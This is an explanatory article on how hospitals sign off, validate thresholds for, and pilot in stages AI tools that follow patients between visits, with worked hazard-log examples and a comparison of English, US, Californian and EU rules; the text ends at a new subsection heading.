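# Clinical sign-off and staged pilots before AI care-coordination tools reach patients

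## What AI care-coordination tools do and why they are introduced in stages

An AI care-coordination tool is software that follows patients between visits, handles routine contacts and routes cases to clinicians. It may text a patient the day after she leaves hospital, monitor her home blood pressure readings, sort her messages to her doctor, or renew a long-standing prescription. Most of these contacts need no action from a doctor or nurse. The tool has to identify the few that do, sometimes within the hour, and escalate them, which means handing them to a person.

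Health systems want these tools because following up with patients by hand takes a great deal of staff time. The tools save time by handling some contacts without a clinician's review, which also creates the danger. If a tool wrongly clears a patient, nobody sees the case, and the error may surface only when the patient goes to an emergency department. Careful hospitals therefore introduce a tool in stages, starting with tests in which it cannot affect anyone's care.

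### Four kinds of tool

Check-ins after a hospital stay are the oldest kind. Inouye, Bouras and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting readmission of heart failure patients using automated follow-up calls*, used automated calls with 1,095 discharged patients to learn whether people's own reports of their health could pick out those likely to return. Newer versions come closer to conversation. Dora, a telephone assistant from the British company Ufonia, rings patients after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters. Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, describe what happens next: a fixed algorithm turns the answers into a Pass or a Fail, and a clinician reviews the report. (In a coming trial a large language model will run the conversation, but the fixed algorithm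 will still make the recommendation.)

In the Canadian home-monitoring programme described in *Experiences of Older Adults and Caregivers With Home Telemonitoring for Heart Failure*, a voice-activated tablet asked patients daily about breathing, cough, sleep and other warning signs, while a smartwatch and a scale sent readings to nurses. Programmes like this have a mixed record. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) recount the Tele-HF trial, in which the average patient set off 35 alerts needing staff contact over six months. There was no agreed response to these alerts, and readmissions and deaths did not fall. A later trial, TIM-HF2, had physicians on duty around the clock and cut deaths by 30%. Kim and colleagues attribute the early failures largely to an excess of unfiltered alerts. They have an interest in that explanation because they work for AnsibleHealth, which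 built an AI agent to filter alerts. Still, the contrast between the trials suggests that monitoring helps most when someone is available to act on the readings.

Message triage relies on what the patient chooses to write. Kaiser Permanente's medical group in Southern California built a tool that labels messages by topic and moves urgent ones to the top. The Permanente Federation gives the example of a patient who writes that he feels weak and cannot move his arm, without knowing how little time he has to reach an emergency room. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that the tool was 81% accurate and cut response time by nearly 17 hours. Sorting also keeps some messages out of a physician's own inbox. Of 4.8 million messages that the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research counted, other staff or regional physicians and pharmacists resolved 31.9%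 before they got there. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) points out that ranking can push a low-urgency message to the bottom of the list repeatedly as newer ones arrive above it.

Prescription renewal goes further than other care-coordination tasks because the tool is making a treatment decision. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US body that evaluates health technology, describes a Utah pilot that lets an AI system renew routine prescriptions with no human involved.

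### One contact from start to finish

A texting programme at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia is a simple example of how a patient's request reaches staff. Bressman, Long and colleagues (2022) ran it for seven months in one primary care practice and described it in *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program*. The day after enrolment, patients received a text asking whether they needed any help. If they answered no, nothing further happened. If they answered yes, a second text asked them to choose a category, such as feeling unwell or needing help with medication. Their answers went to an inbox in the practice's record system, which staff read during business hours. Staff phoned patients back within one business day, usually the same day. The programme produced 301 escalations, about 1.4 a day, which the team found manageable.

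The software uses essentially no AI, so its weak points are easy to see. It accepted only "Y", "Yes", "N" or "No" to its opening question. Profka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program*, later studied 1,731 patients who had replied to a larger version. In one group of 170 patients, who were older on average than the others, about 41% of messages got an error reply because they came too late or in the wrong form. Valid replies can also sit in the inbox, so a patient who texts "yes" on a Friday evening may wait until Monday for a response, and better language software would not change that.

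Voice systems can also miss what patients tell them. In a Dutch study of Dora, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), the system failed to catch two patients' reports of new floaters. When it asked again, both said no, and it recorded the symptom as absent. Short answers are a wider problem. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examines a clinical voice agent in live use that decides what to escalate from the transcript alone. About 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long. Five language models, given the transcripts, each flagged only three or four of the 39 one-word turns in which the patient was frustrated. Frustration is different from heart failure, but a flat "fine" gives software equally little information about either, and a system that must choose whether to escalate will tend to treat the absence of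 a complaint as a sign that the patient is well.

### The two errors and how to count them

The threshold is the score, reading or rule at which the tool escalates. It can be as simple as one answer on an automated call. In the trial protocol *Coordinating Health Care With Artificial Intelligence–Supported Technology for Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a patient triggers an alert by rating her general health as "poor", saying that her symptoms affect daily life "extremely", or scoring her confidence with her medicines at 1 or 2 out of 7. Other tools combine signals. *Digital Home-Based Self-Monitoring System for People with Heart Failure* describes SmartHeart, an Australian system with a rule for each combination of sensor readings and symptoms. Its developers checked the resulting messages with clinicians at three hospitals.

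At any escalation threshold, the tool can make two kinds of error. A missed escalation (a false negative) leaves a patient who needed a clinician without one, which can delay treatment of a serious illness. An over-escalation (a false positive) sends a clinician a case that did not need one. The harm from over-escalation is more diffuse, because it takes up staff time that other patients need and because people who see mostly false alarms start to skim them.

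Three measures describe how often each happens:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases needing a clinician that the tool escalates.
- **Specificity** is the share of cases not needing a clinician that the tool leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of escalations that did need a clinician.

In the Dutch cataract study, the AI tool Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients a week after surgery. Clinicians who phoned the same 87 without seeing Dora's results found one who needed a change in care, and Dora had flagged that patient. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but its specificity was 42% and its positive predictive value was 2% (one in 51). Because the sensitivity estimate is based on a single patient, its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%.

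Moving the threshold usually reduces one type of error but increases the other. Kim and colleagues ran three systems on the same 467 home readings and compared each system's output with the majority view of three clinicians on which readings needed action within a day.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 98.1% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Limits based on each patient's own recent readings | 18.3% | 93.9% | 46.3% |
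| AnsibleHealth's AI agent | 88.5% | 85.7% | 63.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent strikes the best balance. It raised 52 false alarms, compared with 148 for the fixed limits, but it missed 12 of the 104 readings that needed action, while the fixed limits missed two. Whether 96 fewer false alarms justify ten more misses is a clinical judgement that depends on what happens after those misses. The three clinicians agreed unanimously on only 43% of the readings, so the majority may have been wrong about some of the "misses".

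Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how rare serious cases are, so a test set with too many of them makes a tool's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 cases scripted by physicians with 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Two thirds of the scripted cases contained a hazard, compared with 8.2% of the real messages. One screening set-up caught 85.5% of the real hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, and only about one flag in ten was correct.

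### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital sends heart-failure patients home with a scale and a tool that checks on them every day. The tool asks about breathlessness, swelling and sleep, and records the patient's morning weight, because a failing heart lets fluid build up and sudden weight gain can be an early sign of this. It then either closes the check-in with a routine reply or escalates it to a queue for a clinician to contact the patient that day.

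The tool handles 1,000 check-ins a day, and in 20 of them the patient needs same-day contact with a clinician. A tool that never escalated anyone would be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure. The important measures are how many of those 20 check-ins the tool escalates and how many of the other 980 it escalates unnecessarily.

### Levels of autonomy

The harm a wrong decision can do depends partly on who must approve it first. PHTI's February 2026 report, developed from a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies, sets out a scale for software that manages blood pressure.

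| Level | What happens with a patient's blood pressure |
|---|---|
| No AI | The clinician gives standard care without software support |
| 1. Assistive | A device displays the trend; the clinician decides on any change of medication |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI recommends a change or escalates an out-of-range reading; the clinician must approve |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The AI tells the patient to change her dose under an approved algorithm; clinicians step in only if a safety threshold is crossed |
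| 4. Full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician overseeing it |

PHTI places most commercial products at levels 1 and 2. It calls level 4 hypothetical because no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration works without oversight.

The scale fits prescribing better than follow-up. If a clinician reviews every case that the invented heart-failure tool escalates, the tool is nominally at level 2. But no clinician approves the check-ins that the tool closes by itself, and any missed escalation would be among those. A hospital that describes its tool as semi-autonomous should be able to say who, if anyone, reviews the patients the tool clears.

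Participants in the PHTI workshop compared a gradual rise through the levels to the training of clinical residents, who earn independence as they show competence. The comparison is good up to a point, but a supervisor can ask a resident why she sent a patient home, while a hospital often cannot get even a general account of how a vendor's software works. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a randomised trial, reports that the investigators could not obtain details of the AI models in their own intervention because the software was proprietary and another company had bought the supplier. Without such details, hospitals are left to observe what a tool does, starting where it cannot harm anyone.

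### The stages

The process starts with clinical sign-off, in which a named clinician records that she accepts the tool's remaining risk for a stated use, version and patient group. She works from a hazard log, which lists the ways the tool could harm a patient, each with its severity, likelihood, control and owner. For the heart-failure tool, writing that log might reveal that nobody staffs the queue on Sundays. Since her acceptance covers only the stated use, she must reassess the risk before each later step changes that use.

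A review on paper cannot supply an error rate, so the hospital validates the threshold by running the tool over past cases and counting missed cases and false alarms at each possible setting. Past data can also expose gaps in the tool's inputs. *AI-based detection of worsening heart failure from low-resolution telemonitoring data* (2026) describes a model that its developers tested entirely on old records from Swedish patients. The patients had weighed themselves daily, but the developers left weight out of the model to keep the data consistent. A hospital whose nurses rely on weight would want to know that early. Old records have usually been cleaned, though. The test messages in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* were filtered several times to keep pairs in which one patient was clearly more urgent than the other, while in many pairs from a real inbox the difference is less clear.

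A silent trial (or shadow mode) runs the tool on live patient data while hiding its output from those giving care. At this stage, the hospital sees practical problems such as scales that fail to transmit, patients who skip days, and the size of the queue on a Monday morning. Usual care continues and provides an independent check on the tool. The Dutch cataract study came close to this design, although the patients did take Dora's calls. Four weeks after surgery, Dora failed to identify four of 98 patients whose clinic visit led to an unexpected change in care. Three of them had no symptoms, and the eye doctor found their inflammation with a slit lamp. A clinician who listened to recordings of the same calls heard no symptoms that Dora had missed. The misses came from the limits of a telephone check, so comparing Dora only with people listening to the same calls would not have revealed them.

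In a supervised pilot, the tool's decisions begin to affect care for a limited group of patients while a clinician reviews them. The review may happen before a decision takes effect (pre-issuance review) or afterwards (retrospective review). This stage is the first chance to learn how patients and staff behave when the tool's decisions have real consequences. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes a chat assistant that the company offered to half its patients, a large group for a first pilot, in the summer of 2025. Clinicians read every clinical interaction daily for seven weeks. They judged 96% of the responses accurate, but found that the assistant had classified and routed only 80% of queries appropriately, even after a formal analysis of possible failures and deliberate attempts to break it.

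Some participants in the PHTI workshop worried about the harm that caution could do. They wanted AI compared with the care patients get today, which for many is little or none, and they disagreed about whether to start with low-risk patients or with sicker patients, who could benefit most. Their concern is strong where nobody follows up with patients, but weaker where the tool would replace a nurse's call that already works, because a missed escalation would then leave the patient worse off than before.

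Wider use follows the pilot, and clinicians then check only a sample of decisions. A health system can expand the range of tasks as well as the number of patients. WellSpan, a US system that appears in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), first had its telephone agent answer questions about opening hours, directions and parking. Using a tool with more patients reveals rare failures and brings in groups that the pilot did not include. A good pilot result also may not recur at a larger scale. In the Penn texting pilot, the odds that a patient would need emergency or hospital care within 30 days were 41% lower than in a comparison practice one floor away. Profka and colleagues report that the benefit did not reappear when the Penn researchers ran a randomised trial across 30 practices.

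## Clinical sign-off: who signs, on what evidence, and what the rules require

A vendor selling a care-coordination tool will usually supply accuracy figures, any regulatory clearance, and some account of the tool's safety. Unlike these materials, clinical sign-off commits someone at the hospital by putting one clinician's name to the decision.

England's two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, each require a clinical safety officer. NHS England's 2026 consultation, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, describes these officers as the people who review the risks, ensure that someone manages them before a system goes live, and give clinical sign-off. A hospital in a country without this formal role has to work out for itself what sign-off means.

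### What the signature covers

A signature on just "the heart-failure tool" would mean very little, because the danger depends on how the hospital uses it. The record needs at least six entries, shown below for the invented heart-failure tool, each with a change that would void the sign-off.

| Item | Entry for the heart-failure tool | A change that voids the sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Daily check-in after discharge; the tool closes the check-in or escalates it for same-day contact | The tool starts advising patients to take an extra water tablet |
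| Patient group | English-speaking adults with heart failure, discharged home from two named wards | The kidney clinic enrols its own patients |
| Software version | The release that the hospital tested, including its language model and the wording of its questions | The vendor replaces the language model |
| Thresholds | New or worse breathlessness, or a weight gain of 2 kg in three days | Someone raises the weight limit to shorten the queue |
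| Staffing of the queue | A heart-failure nurse reads it from 8 am to 8 pm every day, with a named deputy | Weekend cover lapses |
| Remaining risk | The expected number of missed escalations, with its uncertainty, and the hazards still open | Staff find more misses than expected, or a new kind of harm |

Intended use needs careful wording because one piece of software can have two uses. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester prepared to use an AI system that reads chest X-rays. The system can mark abnormalities on an image for the clinician viewing it. It can also run in the background and set the order in which clinicians read X-rays. British and European device rules treat these as separate uses. A similar distinction applies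 to care-coordination tools. Summarising every check-in for a nurse is far less risky than choosing which check-ins the nurse sees, even if a vendor sells both functions under one name.

The signed record should include the thresholds because the hospital often sets them. The X-ray system looks for up to 124 findings, and each site must choose in advance which of them move an X-ray up the queue. Bramley and colleagues compared three lists of findings. The list of 18 caught 90.8% of known lung cancers and moved 10.8% of routine X-rays up the queue. The list of 41 caught 97.3% and moved up 37.9%. The clinicians chose a list of 32, which caught 95.9% and moved up 21.6%. All three lists used the same software, so a signature that named only the product would have covered any of them.

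The entry for remaining risk should state the limits of the evidence alongside the main result. The 95.9% sensitivity in Manchester counts only cancers where the radiologist's original report described an abnormality. Bramley and colleagues excluded cancers that were invisible on the X-ray or unreported, reasoning that faster reading would not have helped those patients. They also assumed that 1% of routine X-rays showed a detectable cancer, because their silent trial was too short to follow patients up. Both choices are reasonable and the paper discloses them, but a clinician who copied "95.9% sensitivity" into a sign-off without them would be accepting a risk that nobody had measured. The reported negative predictive value of 99.95% (the share of unflagged X-rays that are free of cancer) calls for even more caution, since at 1% prevalence a system that flagged nothing would score 99%.

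Staffing is the item most likely to lapse without anyone noticing, because the tool doesn't record a nurse's long-term sick leave the way a software release is numbered and dated. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises physicians in its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) to ask what is assumed about clinicians' capacity to use a tool's output. The heart-failure tool's safety figures are based on a nurse reading each escalation the same day. If she doesn't, the figures no longer describe the service patients are getting. An expiry date on the sign-off helps because someone then has to check the rota again, even when nothing appears to have changed.

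### The maker's sign-off and the hospital's

The maker and the hospital each need their own sign-off because each knows things the other does not. The maker knows how the software works, where it failed in testing and what the next release will contain, while the hospital knows its patients, its staff and how it operates on weekends.

Under DCB0129, the maker's clinical safety officer signs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is safe enough for its stated use. A hazard log supports the safety case. DCB0160 requires the hospital to build its own safety case and hazard log for its deployment. The hospital can start from the maker's documents but cannot simply adopt them.

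Trouble tends to arise when the vendor's log relies on a control that hospital staff must carry out. Suppose the vendor's log lists "clinical staff review every escalation within two hours" as the control for delayed treatment. The vendor's safety officer rates the risk as low on that basis and signs. At the hospital, nurses read the queue once each morning. Both logs may look complete, but a patient who reports breathlessness at noon waits until the next day. The hospital's signatory should therefore find out who will carry out each control in the vendor's log that depends on hospital staff. If she can't name someone for a control, the vendor's risk rating does not apply to her hospital.

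Some NHS suppliers face another check. The supplier requirements in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* include a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, all good enough for a hospital or practice to make an informed risk assessment. If the supplier passes, NHS England's clinical safety group issues a Clinical Authority to Release. This is useful assurance about the supplier, but the buyer still has to assess the risk itself, since the documents would otherwise not need to support that assessment.

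Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is evidence about the maker's product, so it covers at most the maker's half of the sign-off, although American hospitals sometimes treat it as sufficient. The most common route to market, known as 510(k), requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The AMA points out that this does not always require clinical testing, and it urges physicians to do careful checks of their own.

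### Who may sign, and how independent she must be

In England a clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional. The NHS England consultation raises the possibility of opening the role to experienced people without registration, perhaps with extra training or supervision by a registered professional. There is a decent case for this, since focus groups told NHS England that officers' skills and support vary between organisations, and a good safety engineer may be better than a busy doctor at spotting how a system fails. But deciding whether a one-day delay is tolerable for a breathless patient is a clinical judgement, and a registered clinician can lose her registration for making it recklessly. On balance, registration seems more valuable for the person who signs for the hospital than for the person who signs for the manufacturer.

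No federal rule in the United States creates an equivalent role. A hospital there may give the decision to a committee, which brings in nursing, IT and legal staff, but each member can easily assume that another has read the hazard log. One clinician should still sign, with the committee as advisers.

Neither English standard requires an outsider's signature. The maker appoints its own safety officer, so the hospital's signatory may be the first person in the chain with no interest in the sale. The hospital has to keep her independent. She should have no shares in the vendor, receive no consulting fees or research money from it, and not be the manager whose budget savings depend on the launch. She also needs a real power to refuse, with a route to the board if someone overrules her.

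Clinical sign-off can be independent even when the vendor takes part. Bramley's co-authors include employees of the companies that made the X-ray software and supplied its platform. The supplier, drawing on its knowledge of the software, worked with the clinical leads to sort the findings into provisional priority groups. Radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians from the seven trusts then reviewed the data and chose the final list.

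The same division works for evidence. A vendor can run the tests, provided that the hospital gets the results case by case and can recalculate the figures. The AMA's warning signs for physicians include the word "validated" with no explanation of how, a single headline accuracy figure, and claims of no notable bias without results for subgroups. If a vendor can offer nothing beyond these, the signatory has no basis for signing off.

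### One entry in the hazard log

The hazard log makes general worries about safety specific enough to act on. The entry below concerns the heart-failure tool's most obvious danger, which is failing to escalate when a patient reports breathlessness. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient reports breathlessness and the tool closes the check-in |
| Possible causes | Speech recognition loses the words; the patient says "a bit puffed" and the tool does not recognise it; she mentions breathlessness, then plays it down when the tool asks again |
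| Harm | Fluid builds up for a day or more before anyone treats it, leading to emergency admission or death |
| Severity | Major |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium |
| Controls | A fixed rule, separate from the language model, escalates any mention of new or worse breathlessness even if the patient withdraws it; unclear answers also escalate; during the pilot a nurse reads every closed check-in |
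| Evidence | In 400 recorded check-ins that mentioned breathlessness, the tool with these rules escalated 392; the nurse's review log will show whether live results match |
| Likelihood after controls | Low |
| Owner | The lead heart-failure nurse, by name; the vendor's safety officer must correct faults in speech recognition |

In the Dutch cataract study, Dora missed two patients' floaters because the patients denied having them when asked a second time. The rule that a later denial cannot cancel an earlier report is meant to prevent this.

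On the NHS severity scale, a hazard that could kill one patient is Major and one that could kill several is Catastrophic. The entry above is Major because it describes one conversation going wrong. But if a software update disabled the breathlessness rule, the tool would miss every patient with breathlessness. That hazard needs its own entry, a Catastrophic rating and a different control, such as a scripted test call after each release.

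The likelihood ratings are looser. The safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which concerns referrals from England's urgent-care telephone line, uses a five-step scale from very low to very high. "Low" means that the event could occur but on the great majority of occasions will not. The heart-failure tool fits that definition for any single report, since it missed only 8 of 400, or 2%. But if 10 of the hospital's 1,000 daily check-ins include a report of breathlessness, the tool would wrongly close one of them every five days at that rate, or about 73 a year. The rating would still be correct, but a signatory who sees only the word "low" is unlikely to expect 73 misses a year. The log should give both the rate per report and the expected number per year.

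Some controls are also more reliable than others. The fixed rule works at any hour, whether or not anyone remembers it. The nurse's review depends on her time and attention, and it will end or shrink when the pilot does, so the signatory has to review the likelihood rating at that point. Hospitals commonly also tell patients to phone the emergency number if they feel worse. They should, but this is weak protection against this hazard, because the patient believes she has already told somebody and a routine closing message may have reassured her.

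The lead nurse owns the entry because she, unlike the vendor, can change the rota, reopen the threshold or stop enrolment. The entry gives the vendor a separate task because the nurse cannot repair speech recognition. A related hazard, in which the tool escalates correctly but nobody reads the queue, needs its own entry. Its controls are staffing and an alarm for unread cases, since a better language model would not reduce the hazard.

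Once the log is complete, the signatory compares the remaining risk with the risk under the care that patients would otherwise get. 73 missed reports a year may be an improvement if nurses now phone each patient twice a week, because they too will miss breathlessness that begins between calls. It probably isn't an improvement if nurses already phone every day.

### England: a legal duty softer than it sounds

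DCB0129 and DCB0160 have their legal basis in section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England confirms in the background paper to the review that health and care bodies must "have regard to" these standards. This means they must take the standards seriously and should have a good reason for departing from them, but they don't have an absolute duty to comply. The consultation document for the same review calls the standards mandatory, which suggests more legal force than they have.

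Since July 2025 the government has been able to issue information standards that organisations must follow, and since February 2026 such standards can also cover IT providers. Neither change applies automatically to the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, which date from 2018, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. Meanwhile, much of the pressure on makers to comply comes from contracts. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* notes that buyers routinely check for compliance with DCB0129 during procurement, so a supplier that ignores it may struggle to sell to the NHS, whatever the law requires.

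NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. It held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025, and all of them named the governance of AI as a gap in the standards. The groups also wanted better monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. One question was whether the implementation guidance should cover AI. Until the revised standards are published, hospitals have to apply a general method for software risk to tools whose behaviour can change with a patient's phrasing.

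The UK may eventually write staged introduction into device regulation. In September 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the medical device regulator, published an independent commission's recommendations, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in steps. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares this to British learner drivers' L-plates. A model would begin under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by showing that it performs safely. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the early stage could take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, under extra risk controls.

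This would be a considerable change, because the regulator would have a say in stages that hospitals now design themselves. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), reports that the MHRA has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but that its response does not immediately change the law.

English hospitals also have to decide whether a pilot is research, which would require ethical review. The Manchester trusts ran their X-ray project as a service evaluation, without formal ethical approval. This is easy to defend because clinicians never saw the AI's output. A supervised pilot in which the tool closes real check-ins is harder to classify. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) told the commission that people need greater clarity about when work on AI counts as research. A hospital that is unsure should get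 a written answer before it enrols anyone.

### United States: the patient-facing tool as a medical device

Under American law, whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do and for whom. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, and must let the professional review the basis of each recommendation so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

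These statutory conditions are legally binding, and the FDA explains how it interprets them in its non-binding guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. Under the revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a professional a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The revision did not extend the exemption to software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers.

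The heart-failure tool is a poor fit for the exemption. It talks to patients, and its closing message in effect tells them that they don't need a clinician today. The nurse can read the reasons for every escalation in her queue, so a vendor might argue that she is the real user. But she never sees the check-ins that the tool closes without escalating, so she cannot review the basis for closing them.

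A tool outside the exemption does not always need FDA clearance. Under a separate policy on device software, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk functions, including symptom checklists that tell people when to consult a clinician. A vendor could argue that a daily check-in is little more than such a checklist. That argument weakens as the tool does more, such as interpreting weight trends or replacing a nurse's call. The hospital's signatory doesn't have to settle the legal question, but she should have the vendor's position in writing, including which function it covers. The AMA advises physicians to confirm a tool's regulatory status early, partly because it affects liability.

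If the tool is a device without clearance, the pilot itself may fall under federal rules. Part 812 of the FDA's regulations defines an investigation as research involving one or more people to determine whether a device is safe or effective. Calling the pilot "quality improvement" does not take it outside that definition. Much then depends on the level of risk:

- **Significant risk.** The device could seriously endanger a patient's health, for example because it has a substantial role in diagnosis or treatment. The sponsor needs approval from the FDA and from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews the ethics of research, before it starts.
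- **Nonsignificant risk.** The sponsor needs the review board's approval and must meet shorter requirements on consent, monitoring and records, but makes no application to the FDA.

The sponsor makes the first assessment of risk, and the review board can disagree with it. For the heart-failure tool, the risk category would probably depend on the design of the pilot. If nurses keep making their usual calls, they have a good chance of catching a missed escalation within a day or two, and a board could reasonably accept the lower category. If the tool replaces those calls, the same miss could go unnoticed until the patient is in an ambulance. Part 812 also exempts some noninvasive diagnostic devices whose results clinicians confirm by an established method before relying on them, and a silent trial may qualify. A cleared device used according to its label is generally exempt too.

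In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up a formal governance structure, protect patients' data, be open with patients, check for risk and bias, train staff, continually monitor quality, and report safety events confidentially. Hospitals can keep their accreditation without following it, but after an accident, a lawyer or board member may ask why the hospital ignored its accreditor's advice.

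The AMA's guide, last updated in February 2026, is closer to a list of questions for the signatory. It has physicians establish who reviews the tool's output and acts on it, who monitors performance after launch, and how the provider will review and approve the vendor's updates. It also recommends that emergency triage tools favour sensitivity, even if that means more false alarms. But it expressly leaves the acceptable level of risk to each practice, so a hospital could answer every question in the guide and still not have decided how many missed escalations it will tolerate.

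### California: review by a clinician changes what patients must hear

States can add their own duties or remove existing ones, as Utah did when it waived licensing rules for its prescription-renewal pilots. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

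California does not require the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A nurse's review of the heart-failure tool's reply therefore removes the requirement if she does it before the reply goes out. If she reads it that evening, after the patient has received it, the hospital should assume that the notice was necessary. Advance review is not practical for a live telephone conversation, so a generative voice agent that discusses symptoms will need the notice on every call.

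The exemption lets a hospital drop the notice even if a clinician approves messages very quickly, because the statute sets no standard for how carefully she must read them. Patients would then get less warning about AI, though her review might do little to protect them. For a pilot, it seems better to keep the notice even when a clinician approves the messages. The notice adds only a sentence, and patients who know they are talking to software may be quicker to ask for a person when it misinterprets what they say.

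### European Union: strict duties on a later timetable

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A care-coordination tool can count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, as much software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions does. It can also count as high-risk if it is used to triage emergency patients, a use the Act lists by name.

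Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can properly oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily), override a decision and stop the system. Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. For the heart-failure tool, this would rule out a junior administrator who watches the queue but cannot suspend the tool when it malfunctions.

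Article 9 comes closest to addressing escalation thresholds. Before release, the maker must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. These are pass marks for the test, such as a minimum sensitivity, and differ from the reading at which the tool escalates a patient. In practice, the maker would have to choose an escalation threshold to run the test. A hospital that later changes that threshold is using the tool under conditions the test did not cover.

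The Act also regulates testing in real-world conditions before a system reaches the market. Article 60, as enacted in 2024, covers the uses the Act lists by name. The maker needs a plan approved by the national authority, informed consent from participants in most cases, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Testing can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Medical devices have their own EU rules on clinical investigations, but neither those rules nor Article 60 requires a maker to run a real-world test.

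Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing device law still applies, so the delay does not free European hospitals to use uncertified devices.

### Which rules require a validated threshold or a staged pilot

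| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Validated escalation threshold | Staged pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 (makers, England) | Legal duty to have regard; often a contractual standard | No set figure; the maker must support its risk controls with evidence | Not required |
| DCB0160 (users, England) | Legal duty to have regard | No set figure; the hospital must support its risk controls with evidence | Not required |
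| US device law and Part 812 | Binding law | Depends on the device and its route to market | Not required; regulates a pilot that counts as an investigation |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Nonbinding guidance | Not required | Not required |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Voluntary guidance | Recommends testing and monitoring; the hospital sets the level | Left to the hospital |
| AMA guide | Voluntary guidance | Recommends checking performance data; the practice sets the level | Left to the practice |
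| California AB 3030 | Binding state law | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | The maker must test against pass marks fixed in advance | Not required; regulates real-world testing |

A hospital could therefore comply with every rule in the table that now applies to it and still switch on the heart-failure tool for all its patients on the same day. The English standards come closest to preventing this, because a safety officer would struggle to justify a "low" likelihood without local evidence, but they still depend on the officer being willing to refuse to sign.

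The purchase contract is the hospital's best way to make stricter terms binding. It can require the vendor to hand over case-level test results, give notice before any update, and keep the old version running until the hospital's signatory approves the new one. It can also make payment for wider use conditional on the pilot's results. These terms are much easier to get before the hospital signs the contract than after the tool has missed an escalation.

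## Choosing and validating the escalation thresholds

The sign-off record for the invented heart-failure tool contains two thresholds: new or worse breathlessness, and a weight gain of 2 kg in three days. The clinician who signs it needs to know why the limit is 2 kg rather than 1.5 kg, and how many patients each limit would miss. How the hospital finds this out depends on how the tool makes its decisions.

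### Rules, cut-offs and a language model's judgement

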